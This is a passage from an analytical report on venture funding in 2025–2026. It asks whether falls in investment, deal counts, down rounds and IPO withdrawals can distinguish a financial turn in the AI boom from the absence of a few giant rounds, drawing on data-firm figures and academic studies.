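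| Ramp, company cards | $8.1 billion, March 2022 | $5.8 billion, August 2023 | $44 billion by mid-2026 |

The mid-2026 values for Stripe and Ramp come from PitchBook and NVCA. Four famous companies are too few to estimate a survival rate, and small companies that close after a down round seldom make the news. But the cases show that a down round can correct an inflated price at a business that is still growing. Stripe and Ramp both passed their old peaks within about three years.

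### AI down rounds in 2025 and 2026

Few AI companies have publicly acknowledged a down round in this boom. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, is an exception. In April 2025 it raised $106 million at a valuation of $6 billion, about 30% below its $8.6 billion valuation in 2021. Later that year it raised more money at the same valuation from investors including Nvidia and Uber. Nuro's earlier valuation dated from the last boom, so the cut reflects 2021 prices more than demand for AI in 2025, and no financial turn followed it within twelve months.

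Gunderson Dettmer reports that several AI companies had down rounds at Series C in 2025 but does not name the companies. Some down rounds were to be expected, since AI companies made up 63% of its deals at that stage. AI companies raised a disproportionately large share of the money at every stage except Series C, and Gunderson Dettmer attributes that exception partly to the down rounds.

The best-known AI valuation cut of 2026 is not a down round so far. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion in October. In December, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round and had reduced both the amount and the target valuation.

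These reports are evidence of weaker demand, but there is no base rate to compare them with. Companies often ask for more than they get, and the public hears about it only when a company is famous enough that someone leaks the talks. OpenAI's last full round, in early 2026, gave it a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so even the reduced October target was 47% higher. If OpenAI completes the new round at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, more than a third below its original target, it will still count as an up round in the statistics.

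## How to tell a funding slowdown from the absence of a few giant deals

A fall in total venture investment is not enough to distinguish a broad slowdown from the absence of a few giant deals. US companies raised 63% less venture capital in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first, but they completed about 9% more funding rounds. The total fell because a few AI companies had raised very large sums in the first quarter and did not do so again. In the year to mid-2001, venture investment fell by almost as much, 61%, but the number of companies receiving money also dropped by nearly half.

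### Four measures of funding

| Measure | What it detects | How late it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | A change in the total supply of capital | Weeks after the quarter ends | A few giant rounds can dominate it |
| Number of rounds | Investors backing fewer companies | Weeks, but data firms revise the first counts | It can fall slowly even in a real downturn |
| Time between rounds | Companies waiting longer for money | A year or more | It leaves out companies that never raise again |
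| Share of companies that raise again within a set period | Whether existing companies can still get money | At least the length of the period | The result is old when it arrives |

The money invested in a quarter partly reflects decisions that investors made earlier, because a round can take months to complete.

Counting funding rounds gives a small startup's first round the same weight as OpenAI's $122 billion round, so a few giant deals barely change the total. But a surge of new startups can keep the count steady while existing companies struggle to raise more. PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) estimates that 5,674 of the 9,646 US rounds in the first half of the year were first rounds.

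Early counts are also too low because data firms learn of many small rounds late. NVCA's *$11.3 Billion in Venture Capital Deployed to Startup Ecosystem in Fourth Quarter* counted 962 deals in the fourth quarter of 2015, 16% fewer than in the previous quarter. Three months later, NVCA's *Ninth Consecutive Quarter of More than $10 Billion in Venture Capital Investments* revised the count to 1,021, which reduced the decline to about 11%.

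PitchBook and NVCA now add an estimate for deals reported late, but KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), which uses PitchBook's data, does not appear to. It counts 3,644 US deals in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone comparing that with PitchBook and NVCA's 4,594 for the first quarter would wrongly find a 21% fall.

The average time between rounds can fall at first when funding gets harder, because it leaves out companies that haven't raised again yet. Suppose ten companies raise money on the same day. In ordinary times, five would raise again after 18 months and five after 24, an average gap of 21 months. If investors become cautious, the five stronger companies might still raise after 18 months while the others have to wait 36. At the end of the second year, the average gap among companies that have raised again is only 18 months. It rises to 27 months a year later, when the other five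 raise.

PitchBook and NVCA report that the time between rounds had shortened by mid-2026, especially for AI companies. That suggests easier funding for the companies that raised money, but it leaves out the many unicorns that have raised nothing since 2022. A better calculation would include companies that are still waiting for their next round.

The share of companies that raise again avoids this problem because it also counts companies that fail to raise. But groups are comparable only if they have had the same amount of time to raise again. PitchBook and NVCA found that 12.1% of AI companies that raised their first round in 2025 had raised a second by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. For companies first funded in 2026, the shares were 1.4% and 0.7%, lower because those companies had had six months at most to raise again. If each company is given two years, the final share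 for those first funded in early 2026 can't be calculated until early 2028.

### The first three quarters of 2026

PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) puts US venture investment in the first quarter at $267.2 billion. Five companies raised $195.6 billion of that, or 73.2%: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving car company Waymo and the data software company Databricks.

If those five companies raised nothing in the next quarter and every other deal happened again at the same size, total funding would fall by 73%, to $71.6 billion, and the average deal would shrink from $58 million to $16 million. The number of deals would barely change, dropping from 4,594 to 4,589.

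The next two quarters were less extreme, but much of the fall happened in this way:

| Quarter of 2026 | Total | Without mega-rounds | Estimated deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $267.2 billion | at most $68 billion | 4,594 |
| Second | $144.9 billion | about $58 billion | about 5,050 |
| Third | $98.4 billion | roughly $45–66 billion | 5,012 |

The first-quarter figure excludes the five giant deals and two smaller mega-rounds, by the drone maker Shield AI and the autonomous ship company Saronic. There may have been other mega-rounds. In the second quarter, seven rounds of at least $1 billion raised $87.2 billion, including $65 billion for Anthropic. The second-quarter deal count is the half-year estimate minus the initial first-quarter estimate, so it may be slightly too high.

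The third-quarter total and deal count come from PitchBook and NVCA, but the figure without mega-rounds is a rough estimate based on worldwide data. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), the data firm Crunchbase found that mega-rounds made up about a third of the $159 billion raised worldwide. If they also made up a third of US investment, the rest of US investment was $66 billion. If every one of those mega-rounds was American, the rest was about $45 billion, a fifth less than in the second quarter. Funding outside the largest deals may therefore have slowed modestly, but by much less than the 63% fall in the total.

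A fair comparison of 2026 with 2025 excludes giant deals from both years. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025), a note by a PitchBook analyst, reports that deals of at least $1 billion made up 42.1% of about $250 billion in venture funding in the first three quarters of 2025. The remaining deals averaged $48 billion a quarter, which is less than the total without giant deals in the second quarter of 2026 and near the bottom of the range for the third.

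Smaller deals also held steady. PitchBook and NVCA's percentages imply that rounds under $100 million raised about $94 billion in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025. They raised $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $103 billion at an annual rate.

Worldwide, more companies raised at least $1 billion as total funding fell. Crunchbase counted 14 in the first quarter, 16 in the second and a record 27 in the third. The largest third-quarter rounds, by Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each. KPMG reports 8,341 deals worldwide for that quarter, only 1% fewer than in the second, although the money invested fell by 25%.

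### What happened to deal counts in earlier slowdowns

Any change in total funding comes from a change in the number of deals, their average size, or both. The table separates the two for several periods. The rows use figures from different data firms, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Period | Money invested | Number of deals | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2000 to Q2 2001 | −61% | −48% | −26% |
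| Q3 to Q4 2015, first figures | −32% | −16% | −19% |
| Q1 to Q2 2016 | +20% | −5% | +27% |
| 2021 to 2022 | −34% | −7% | −29% |
| 2022 to 2023 | −30% | −15% | −17% |
| Q1 to Q3 2026 | −63% | +9% | −66% |

The first row uses figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Venture Firms’ Investments in Start-Ups Hit 2-Year Low*, which counts companies rather than deals. Investors put $27.2 billion into 1,873 companies in the second quarter of 2000, and $10.6 billion into 982 a year later. By the first quarter of 2002, the totals had fallen to $6.2 billion and 787 companies, according to SSTI, a US organisation that promotes technology-based economic growth.

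In 2016, larger rounds hid a continuing slowdown. A forecaster who looked only at the amount invested would have thought it was over by the summer. NVCA's *Tenth Consecutive Quarter of More than $10 Billion in Venture Capital Investments* reports that investment rose by 20% in the second quarter, but there were 22% fewer deals than a year earlier. PwC, using another data provider, found that the decline from the 2015 peaks lasted until the end of 2016.

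Deal counts can miss a financial turn. One was under way in 2022, but the 2022 row shows that the number of deals fell by only 7%, because investors mostly put less money into each deal. A steady count in 2026 therefore can't rule out the early stages of a turn. The total raised outside the giant rounds is a better check, because it falls whether investors make fewer deals or smaller ones.

### How often investment falls by 20% or 40%

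KPMG gives US totals for every quarter since the start of 2020, shown here in billions of dollars. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from PitchBook and NVCA. The first-quarter figure differs slightly from the one above because of revisions.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| 2021 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 100.5 |
| 2022 | 79.9 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
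| 2023 | 55.5 | 36.5 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| 2024 | 38.8 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| 2025 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
| 2026 | 268.9 | 144.9 | 98.4 | |

Investment fell by at least 20% from the previous quarter in five of 26 quarters, or 19%. It fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2022, 36% in the third quarter of 2022, 34% in the second quarter of 2023, 46% in the second quarter of 2026 and 32% in the third quarter of 2026. Only the 46% fall exceeded 40%.

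A fall can reasonably be said to have lasted a year if investment stayed at least 20% below its previous level for four quarters in a row. All three falls in 2022 and 2023 meet this test, but they belong to the same downturn, so they amount to little more than one case. It is too early to judge the 2026 falls. The first will probably meet the test even if funding is healthy, because it would fail only if investment returned to $215 billion in a single quarter.

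Older figures add a few cases but can't reliably show how often falls last, because they come mostly from periods that people studied after something had gone wrong. In early 2001, investment fell by 42% in one quarter, from $20.5 billion to $11.7 billion, SSTI reports. That fall lasted, with investment for the whole of 2002 at $21.2 billion, about half the 2001 total, according to PricewaterhouseCoopers/Venture Economics/NVCA's *Venture Capital Investing Flat in Q4* (2003). The 32% fall at the end of 2015 did not last by the same test, because investment was within 8% of its earlier level two quarters later.

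Of the two known falls of more than 40%, one was part of the dot-com bust and the other followed a quarter that included a $122 billion round, so a forecaster who knows only that investment fell by 40% should not infer much from it.

Comparing whole years smooths out some of the noise but takes longer to reveal a slowdown. In the last downturn, investment over four quarters did not fall 30% below the total for the previous four until the end of 2022, a year after the peak quarter.

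Even this comparison could mislead in 2027. One condition of the combined test for a financial turn is a 30% fall in AI venture investment over twelve months. AI companies raised $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and, judging by PitchBook and NVCA's percentages, about $70 billion in the third quarter. If they keep raising $70 billion a quarter, they will raise $280 billion in the year to June 2027. That would be a third more than in all of 2025, but almost 40% less than in the year to June 2026.

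The venture condition could therefore be met by the middle of 2027 even if investment falls no further than its third-quarter level. The combined test also requires a second condition, which gives some protection against a false signal. A forecaster should still check whether investment outside the mega-rounds has fallen by a similar amount before treating the venture condition as evidence of a turn.

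### Corporate investors

Companies such as Amazon and Nvidia invest in startups partly for business reasons, such as winning a customer or learning about a technology. Their investments can cause large changes in total funding, from which we learn little about what venture funds are doing.

KPMG reports the value of all US rounds in which at least one corporate investor took part. Subtracting these from the total leaves the rounds with no corporate investor:

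| Period | All rounds | With a corporate investor | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | $176.1 billion | $182.5 billion |
| 2022 | $236.5 billion | $110.6 billion | $125.9 billion |
| Q1 2023 | $55.5 billion | $35.0 billion | $20.5 billion |
| Q2 2023 | $36.5 billion | $15.0 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $268.9 billion | $237.9 billion | $31.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $144.9 billion | $92.1 billion | $52.8 billion |

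In 2022, investment in rounds without a corporate investor fell by 31%, nearly as much as total investment, so the downturn was broad. In the second quarter of 2023, the total fell by 34%, but investment in rounds without a corporate investor rose slightly. It had already fallen to a low level, and the total fell later because corporate deals had been unusually large the quarter before. In the second quarter of 2026, the total fell by 46%, while investment in rounds without a corporate investor rose by 70%.

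This measure is also flawed, because if a corporation puts $10 million into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts as investment with corporate involvement. One such decision can move the figures sharply. In the record first quarter of 2026, investment without corporate involvement fell 20% from the previous quarter, which would have been a false alarm.

The same flaw makes it hard to compare corporate investors' role over time. PitchBook and NVCA find that these investors took part in rounds worth 82.6% of the money invested in the first half of 2026. NVCA's *Corporate Venture Groups Participated in One Fifth of All Deals* gives 13% for 2015, but it counts only the corporations' own money. Corporate investors joined about 21% of deals in both periods.

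Corporate investment also depends on the investors' own profits and share prices. If a fall in technology shares leads these companies to invest less, the resulting drop in venture investment shouldn't count as fully separate evidence of a financial turn. Stanford argues that the giant deals of 2025 probably took little money away from other startups, because much of the money in those deals came from large technology companies that were spending heavily on AI anyway. If that's right, an end to the giant deals would not immediately reduce funding for other startups.

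### Suppliers that fund their customers

The signal is even harder to read when a supplier invests in a company that buys its products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. Venture statistics show another $10 billion of investment, and the chipmaker reports another $10 billion of sales.

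Both apparent signs of strong demand come from one exchange. The chipmaker gave up chips that cost it $4 billion and received shares with a stated value of $10 billion. The deal may be sensible if the laboratory succeeds, but it does not show that outside investors would have paid the same price.

Supplier financing can hide a slowdown because suppliers get part of their investment back as sales, which gives them a reason to keep investing after others stop. It can also make the eventual fall sharper. If a chipmaker runs short of cash and stops investing in an AI laboratory, the laboratory buys fewer chips, and the chipmaker loses sales when it most needs the money.

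Something similar happened to telecoms equipment makers around 2000. Lucent agreed to lend the network company Winstar as much as $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Lucent lost a customer and was left with loans that Winstar could not repay.

Stanford describes a "somewhat circular economy" among chipmakers, large language model developers and the big cloud companies. Amazon, which supplies computing power, and Nvidia, which supplies chips, were among the largest investors in OpenAI's $122 billion round. Investment by suppliers does not prove that demand is artificial, because AI laboratories also have paying customers and a supplier may be investing in a business it knows well.

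Ideally, a forecaster would subtract suppliers' investments from the total and track the rest, but companies rarely publish how much each investor contributed. It is easier to check whether an investor that sells nothing to the company led the round and negotiated the price. If several large rounds in a row have no such investor, funding may be weakening even if the total is still rising.

### How a slowdown can cause a turn

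A funding slowdown can cause trouble as well as signal trouble elsewhere. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf explained how in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (2010), a working paper that became *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017). They define financing risk as the danger that later investors will refuse to fund a startup even though its prospects are still good.

Suppose a startup needs $10 million now and another $10 million in a year. There is a 50% chance that its first year of work succeeds. If it does, the second payment creates a business worth $50 million. If it doesn't, investors stop and lose only the first $10 million. The expected gain is:

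50% × ($50 million − $10 million) − $10 million = $10 million

Now suppose there is a probability *p* that nobody will provide the second payment, even if the work succeeds, and the company then becomes worthless. The expected gain is:

50% × (1 − *p*) × $40 million − $10 million

It reaches zero when *p* is 50%. At 60% it is a loss of $2 million, so a sensible investor stays away, even though the startup's technology and chances of success have not changed.

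Every other investor can make the same calculation. If they all expect one another to invest next year, financing risk is low and they invest now, but if they expect one another to hold back, they hold back now, which confirms the expectation. Both outcomes are stable, and the market can switch from one to the other without any bad news about the companies.

Investors can protect a startup by providing the whole $20 million at the beginning, but then they can't stop after a bad first year, and the expected gain drops from $10 million to $5 million. The loss is greater for more experimental companies. If the chance of success were 20% and a successful business were worth $110 million, the expected gain would still be $10 million with two payments but only $2 million with one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does the most harm to the most innovative startups, and that some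 new technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The company needs more money before it can support itself.
- No single investor is willing and able to provide all of it.
- Investors can't firmly commit one another to future rounds.
- Paying in stages is valuable because early results show whether to continue.

Frontier AI laboratories fit some of these better than others. They need repeated rounds, and few investors could fund one alone. But the largest technology companies could support a laboratory for some time, and revenue from customers reduces the amount it has to raise. Unlike the abandoned startup in the example, a failed laboratory would also retain some value in its chips. Raising $122 billion at once gives a laboratory some protection, and its absence from funding totals over the next few quarters would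 be partly a result of having raised so much.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), another paper by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, provides the best-known evidence. It studied US startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but the ones that did had higher valuations and more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. This fits the prediction that investors take bigger risks when they expect plenty of money to be available later. If hot markets had simply led investors to choose worse companies, the successful ones should not have looked better.

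To check that money was causing the change, the 2013 paper used fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Large institutions often commit more money to buyout and venture funds at the same time, for reasons unrelated to any new technology. The result still held. But the paper tests what investors fund in hot and cold markets, and doesn't directly observe them holding back because they expect others to. In practice, such behavior is hard to distinguish from investors independently reacting to the same bad news.

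Venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $74.9 billion in all of 2025, so more new money is available for later rounds. But funds of at least $500 million received 78.1% of it, PitchBook and NVCA report. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026) reports that the number of active investors worldwide fell by 10% in the first quarter, to 9,999. A company with fewer possible backers has more to lose if one of them decides not to invest.

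Crossover funds, which buy both private and listed shares, are especially important for large late rounds. They took part in rounds worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, but in fewer deals than at any time since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA expect that the funds' willingness to invest will depend on how AI listings perform. A poor listing could therefore reduce private funding for companies that have no plans to list.

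Even a misleading fall in the total could start a turn if enough investors took it as a sign that others were pulling out. The figures for 2026 don't suggest this happened. After the 46% fall in the second quarter, the number of US deals held steady and mega-rounds reached a worldwide record. A slowdown caused by financing risk would probably show up first among companies that need money soon. Some with growing sales and good technical results would fail to raise money or would accept much smaller rounds. The number of repeat rounds would also start to fall, even if new startups kept the overall count steady.

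## Whether these signs came before past turns or after them

None of the signs described so far clearly appeared before share prices peaked in the last three financial turns. Withdrawals jumped within three months of the 2000 peak, venture investment first dropped sharply two to fourteen months after each peak, and the highest recorded down-round rates came more than a year later. Share prices often had much further to fall, so even a late sign could have been useful. But similar signs appeared in at least four periods when no turn followed.

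All the delays below run from the peak of the Nasdaq Composite, which came in March 2000, October 2007 and November 2021.

### Listings and withdrawals

The best record of this timing is for 2000. In the first quarter, when the Nasdaq peaked, companies completed 142 IPOs and withdrew or postponed 20, according to WilmerHale's *Tech Stock Swoon Chills Second Quarter 2000 IPO Market* (2000). In the second quarter they completed 103 and withdrew or postponed 85, which raised the share withdrawn or postponed from 12% to 45%.

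The number of completed IPOs fell suddenly, from 66 in March to 37 in April and 25 in May. The Nasdaq fell by almost 8% on Monday, April 3. *Cowering On A Launch Pad Near You* (Nerney, 2000) reported that by Wednesday afternoon, none of the internet companies due to list that week had set a price.

IPO withdrawals were not an early sign of the peak. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reports 63 withdrawn or postponed IPOs in the first half of 1999, or about 32 a quarter in the middle of the boom. The figure for early 2000 was only 20, so a forecaster watching withdrawals would have felt reassured just as prices peaked. The newspaper counts 116 for the first half of 2000 and WilmerHale counts 105, but a difference of about 10% would not reverse the result.

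The IPO market seemed to recover for a while after the April fall, and some people thought the fall was temporary. CNNMoney (2000) quoted an IPO Monitor analyst who saw nothing "to be freaking out about". Companies completed 41 IPOs in June, and the average third-quarter IPO rose 39% on its first day, according to WilmerHale's *Third Quarter 2000 IPO Market Exhibits Strong Results* (2000). Technology companies still made up around 70% of IPOs that quarter, but their share dropped to 48% in the fourth, as WilmerHale's *2000 IPO Market Ends Wild Ride on Down Note* shows.

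The IPO market reached its low much later. Only nine companies listed in the third quarter of 2002, the fewest in any quarter since 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9 IPOs Last Quarter*. Share prices reached their low nine days after that quarter ended.

The evidence for the other two turns is thinner. Ritter counts 157 IPOs in 2006 and 159 in 2007, so listings did not slow before the October 2007 peak. *Bear Market Forming An IPO Famine?* (McIntyre and Ogg, 2008) reports that three companies withdrew their IPOs in the last full week of June 2008, and that two of them, Initiate Systems and Broncus Technologies, blamed the market. These withdrawals came eight months after the peak, and three are too few to give a rate. More companies listed in 2021 than in any year since 2000, and the collapse came in 2022.

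### Venture investment and down rounds

Private funding reacted more slowly in the first two turns. US venture investment was still high in the second quarter of 2000, although the Nasdaq had already fallen as much as 37% below its peak. Investment first fell sharply in the fourth quarter, then fell more sharply in early 2001. After the market peaked in October 2007, PwC and NVCA's quarterly survey did not show a drop of more than 20% until the fourth quarter of 2008. Investment then fell by almost half in early 2009.

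The 2022 turn was faster, with a 20% fall in the first quarter after the peak and a larger one two quarters later.

Venture investors often respond to the stock market, which helps explain the order in which venture funding and the market turn. *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2008) studied US venture investments from 1975 to 1998. It measured how much more investors spent in an industry when its public-market signals improved, such as its share valuations and the number of its companies going public, and compared investors with different amounts of experience in that industry.

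The specialists responded most to share prices, and the success rate of the extra investments made in hot markets was not significantly lower. If venture investors were simply following the crowd, the least experienced should have reacted most strongly and made worse investments in those markets. Gompers and colleagues conclude that good investors use share prices to judge which industries offer opportunities. A fall in venture investment after a fall in share prices may therefore be a sensible response to news that everyone already has. However, the sample ends before the dot-com bust, so it provides little evidence of how the same investors behave in a crash.

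Down rounds lag because companies with cash can put off raising more. If Larkmoor had raised enough in November 2021 to last 18 months, it could have avoided a down round until May 2023. Carta's down-round rate peaked in 2023, when the Nasdaq rose more than 40%.

| Sign | After the March 2000 peak | After the October 2007 peak | After the November 2021 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall in completed IPOs | 1 month | During 2008 | During 2022 |
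| Jump in withdrawals and postponements | 1–3 months | By 8 months, from a few cases | No comparable count |
| First drop of at least 20% in venture investment | 7–9 months | 12–14 months | 2–4 months |
| Highest recorded down-round rate | 22–33 months | 15–17 months | 14–25 months |

Fenwick's down-round figures begin in 2002, so the rate could have been just as high in 2001. The table also gives only the highest rates, and down rounds must have started to increase earlier, perhaps early enough to be somewhat useful. A forecaster would have seen the venture figures several weeks later than the table suggests.

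A sign that comes after the peak can still help investors. At the end of June 2000, when the jump in withdrawals was already clear, the Nasdaq was 21% below its peak, and it fell another 72% from there. After the three withdrawals in June 2008, it fell another 45%. Investors who sold when these signs appeared would have avoided most of the losses.

The same person would also have acted on every similar sign that came to nothing.

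### False alarms

In August 2004, shares were falling and several IPOs had run into trouble. The Sun Journal (2004) listed possible causes, including oil at almost $50 a barrel, the Iraq war and the coming election. Still, companies had withdrawn fewer IPOs than in 2002 or 2003. Google had just become the 123rd company to list that year, and the IPO market went on to have its best year since 2000.

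In October 2011, the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported that withdrawn and delayed listings had reached a three-year high, with 11 companies cancelling and 15 postponing. Coffey (2011), in *Jekyll & Hyde IPO market*, pointed out that the economy had been in poor shape the last time this many companies gave up on listing. But 181 companies were still waiting to list, including 65 that had joined them in the latest quarter. The number of IPOs rose from 81 in 2011 to 93 in 2012 and 158 in 2013.

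A growing queue of companies waiting to list may help distinguish a pause from a turn, because companies are unlikely to file if they expect the market to stay closed. But this test is not reliable, because companies were still filing in August 2000, and half of that month's filers never listed.

IPOs and venture investment both fell in 2015–16, but this was a false alarm because there was no turn under the combined test.

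Klarna and other companies postponed listings in April 2025 after the tariff announcement. But the number of US IPOs rose from 84 in the first quarter to 96 in the second and 111 in the third, before dropping to 83 in the fourth, according to the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)*, which defines IPOs more broadly than Ritter does. A government shutdown closed most of the SEC for six weeks that autumn, so even the fourth-quarter drop may be weak evidence of a change in investor demand.

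The table compares these four false alarms with the two real turns for which there is evidence on withdrawals.

| Period | What happened to listings | Nasdaq's largest fall from its peak by then | What the Nasdaq did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | 85 withdrawals and postponements, up from 20 | 37% | Fell another 72% |
| June 2008 | Three withdrawals in a week | 24% | Fell another 45% |
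| August 2004 | Several troubled IPOs | 19% | Rose about 15% in a year |
| August–October 2011 | 26 withdrawals and delays, a three-year high | 19% | Rose about 15% in a year |
| 2015–16 | IPOs down 43%, then 36% | 18% | Rose more than 25% in a year |
| April 2025 | Klarna and others postponed | 24% | Reached new records that summer |

In all six cases, share prices had already fallen by almost a fifth or more by the time of the listing news. The fall before the 2008 news was no larger than the one in 2025. The fall in 2000 was much deeper, but a forecaster could see that from share prices alone. Nothing in these cases suggests that withdrawals help to tell a turn from a correction once the fall in share prices is known.

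It is harder to tell whether the February 2026 postponements came before or after a turn. They came during a sell-off in software shares. Srivastava, Kalita and Basil (2026) report that Clear Street postponed its IPO and withdrew it a week later, becoming the second company to abandon a listing that month. Agibank went ahead with its reduced offer, and its shares lost nearly 15% within days. The app-marketing company Liftoff Mobile also withdrew, but had filed a new confidential draft by the time of the report.

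A strong second quarter followed. The chip index reached a record, and Cerebras and SpaceX went public, so a prediction that the IPO market would be closed by the summer would have been wrong.

Over a twelve-month period, the February postponements will count as a correct warning if the combined test is met by February 2027. Chip shares have already fallen by more than 40% from their June record. Counting the postponements would be generous, because the companies postponed over software valuations, months before chip shares peaked. A forecaster should still fix the period in advance and accept some lucky hits, because judging each case by its cause makes it too easy to excuse an unreliable sign.

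An apparent surge in withdrawn listings can be a data error. Lowry and Schwert found 48 withdrawals recorded for January 1990 in a widely used database, compared with four the month before and one the month after. They suspected an error and left the month out.

### Why listings follow share prices

Three studies examine why the number of IPOs rises and falls. *Why does IPO volume fluctuate so much?* (Lowry, 2003) compared three explanations. Companies may need more capital at some times than at others. Investors may sometimes be optimistic enough to overpay. Or investors may at times worry less that owners are selling because they know something bad, so companies can sell shares at a smaller discount.

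Lowry tested measures of companies' need for capital, investor optimism and the fear of hidden bad news against the number of IPOs, both for the whole market and for separate industries. The first two had large effects, and the third had a smaller but detectable one. A fall in listings can therefore mean that companies need less capital or that investors are less willing to supply it, and only a fall in supply fits the usual story of a bust.

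To study the order of events, Lowry and Schwert tested whether the past two months of one series improved forecasts of another. They used monthly figures for 1960–97, with data on filings and withdrawals starting in 1985. Because a busy month usually follows a busy month, they counted only the improvement over forecasts based on the second series' own past.

Large first-day gains predicted more IPOs in the following months, a result that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The extra IPOs came mainly from new filings. Large first-day gains also predicted fewer withdrawals, but only when the analysis gave larger IPOs more weight.

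The reverse relationship was weak. The number of IPOs did not reliably predict later first-day gains. On one of the two measures, more withdrawals unexpectedly predicted higher gains. Lowry and Schwert suggest that investors demand a bigger reward for researching new companies when fewer of them list. This result doesn't support the idea that a rise in withdrawals comes before a colder IPO market. It also doesn't mean that withdrawals are good news, because first-day gains are not the same as share prices in general.

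Why would listings arrive in waves if investors and owners were all sensible? Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, built a model to answer this. In it, an inventor with a patent can go public now or wait. Waiting costs money because the patent will expire, but the inventor may get a better price later. Three changes make it worth listing now:

- Investors accept a lower return, so they pay more for the same profits.
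- Profits across the economy look likely to rise.
- Investors become less certain how profitable new companies will be. This raises their value in the model because very successful companies can grow so much.

Inventors wait to list when conditions are poor, and many of them list at once when conditions improve enough. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 10,000 years of this market, with exactly one new invention a month and no mistakes about prices. The simulation produced six-year stretches with no IPOs and single months with more than 30.

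Pástor and Veronesi then checked the predictions against US data for 1960–2002. IPO volume was high after two quarters of strong market returns, and returns tended to be lower in the quarter that followed. IPO volume was not related to how expensive shares were compared with companies' book value, an accounting measure of their net assets. There should have been a link if companies listed mainly because shares were overpriced. Pástor and Veronesi accept that their findings do not disprove the overpricing explanation, and book value is a rough guide to whether a share is too expensive.

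In this model, a company that postpones its listing is simply choosing to wait after prices have fallen. The postponement adds little to the information already in share prices, as Bernstein's results also suggest. Waves of listings can also end without bad news, because the backlog runs out once conditions stop improving.

### Hot IPO markets as a warning

If owners sell when prices are high, plentiful IPOs that investors rush to buy may be a more useful warning sign than cancelled ones. Greenwood and colleagues' finding that companies issued more shares in run-ups that ended in a crash than in those that didn't supports this.

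The best-known evidence comes from Baker and Wurgler, in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*. For each year from 1927 to 1996, they calculated how much of the money companies raised by issuing shares and bonds came from shares, including sales by companies that were already listed. The average was 21%. They then looked at the stock market's return in the next year.

| Shares as a proportion of new issues | Average return next year, larger companies counting for more | Average return next year, all companies counting equally |
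|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of years, below 14% | 14% | 27% |
| Highest quarter of years, above 27% | −6% | −8% |

Investors would not hold shares that they expected to lose money, so Baker and Wurgler concluded from the negative returns that managers had sold shares when they were overpriced.

Critics suggested that the pattern might be an illusion. If companies sell more shares whenever prices rise, sales will keep growing until prices stop rising, so the largest sales will come near the peak even if companies can't predict it. Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler simulated this effect in *Pseudo Market Timing and Predictive Regressions* and found that it explained only about 1% of the predictive power.

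The evidence weakened further when Welch, Goyal and Zafirov repeated the test with data up to 2020 in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*. In both versions of their test, the relationship was strong in the first half of the period, but in the second half it almost disappeared in one version and changed direction in the other. When they forecast each year's return using only earlier data, both versions did worse than predicting the average past return, one of them much worse.

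Such predictors often fail when retested. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested 29 variables from 26 papers. More than a third no longer worked even on the full data, and half of the rest forecast poorly.

Average returns don't show whether crashes came close to IPO waves, so that is worth testing separately. Pástor and Veronesi identify 16 IPO waves between 1960 and 2002. In that time, the S&P 500 fell by at least a third four times, from peaks in 1968, 1973, 1987 and 2000. All four peaks came during a wave or within a year of the end of one. The 1987 wave ended in September, a month before the crash.

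All four peaks fell during a wave or within a year afterwards, but this is only modest evidence because just over half of all months in those 43 years did too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100% ÷ 50%, or about 2. Four peaks placed at random would all fall in such months about 7% of the time.

First-day gains do better. In Ritter's figures, there were eight years between 1980 and 2024 in which at least 100 companies listed and rose by an average of 20% or more on their first day:

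| Year | Average first-day gain | Did a turn begin the next year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 21% | No |
| 1998 | 22% | No |
| 1999 | 71% | Yes |
| 2000 | 56% | Already under way |
| 2013 | 21% | No |
| 2019 | 24% | No |
| 2020 | 42% | Yes |
| 2021 | 32% | Already under way |

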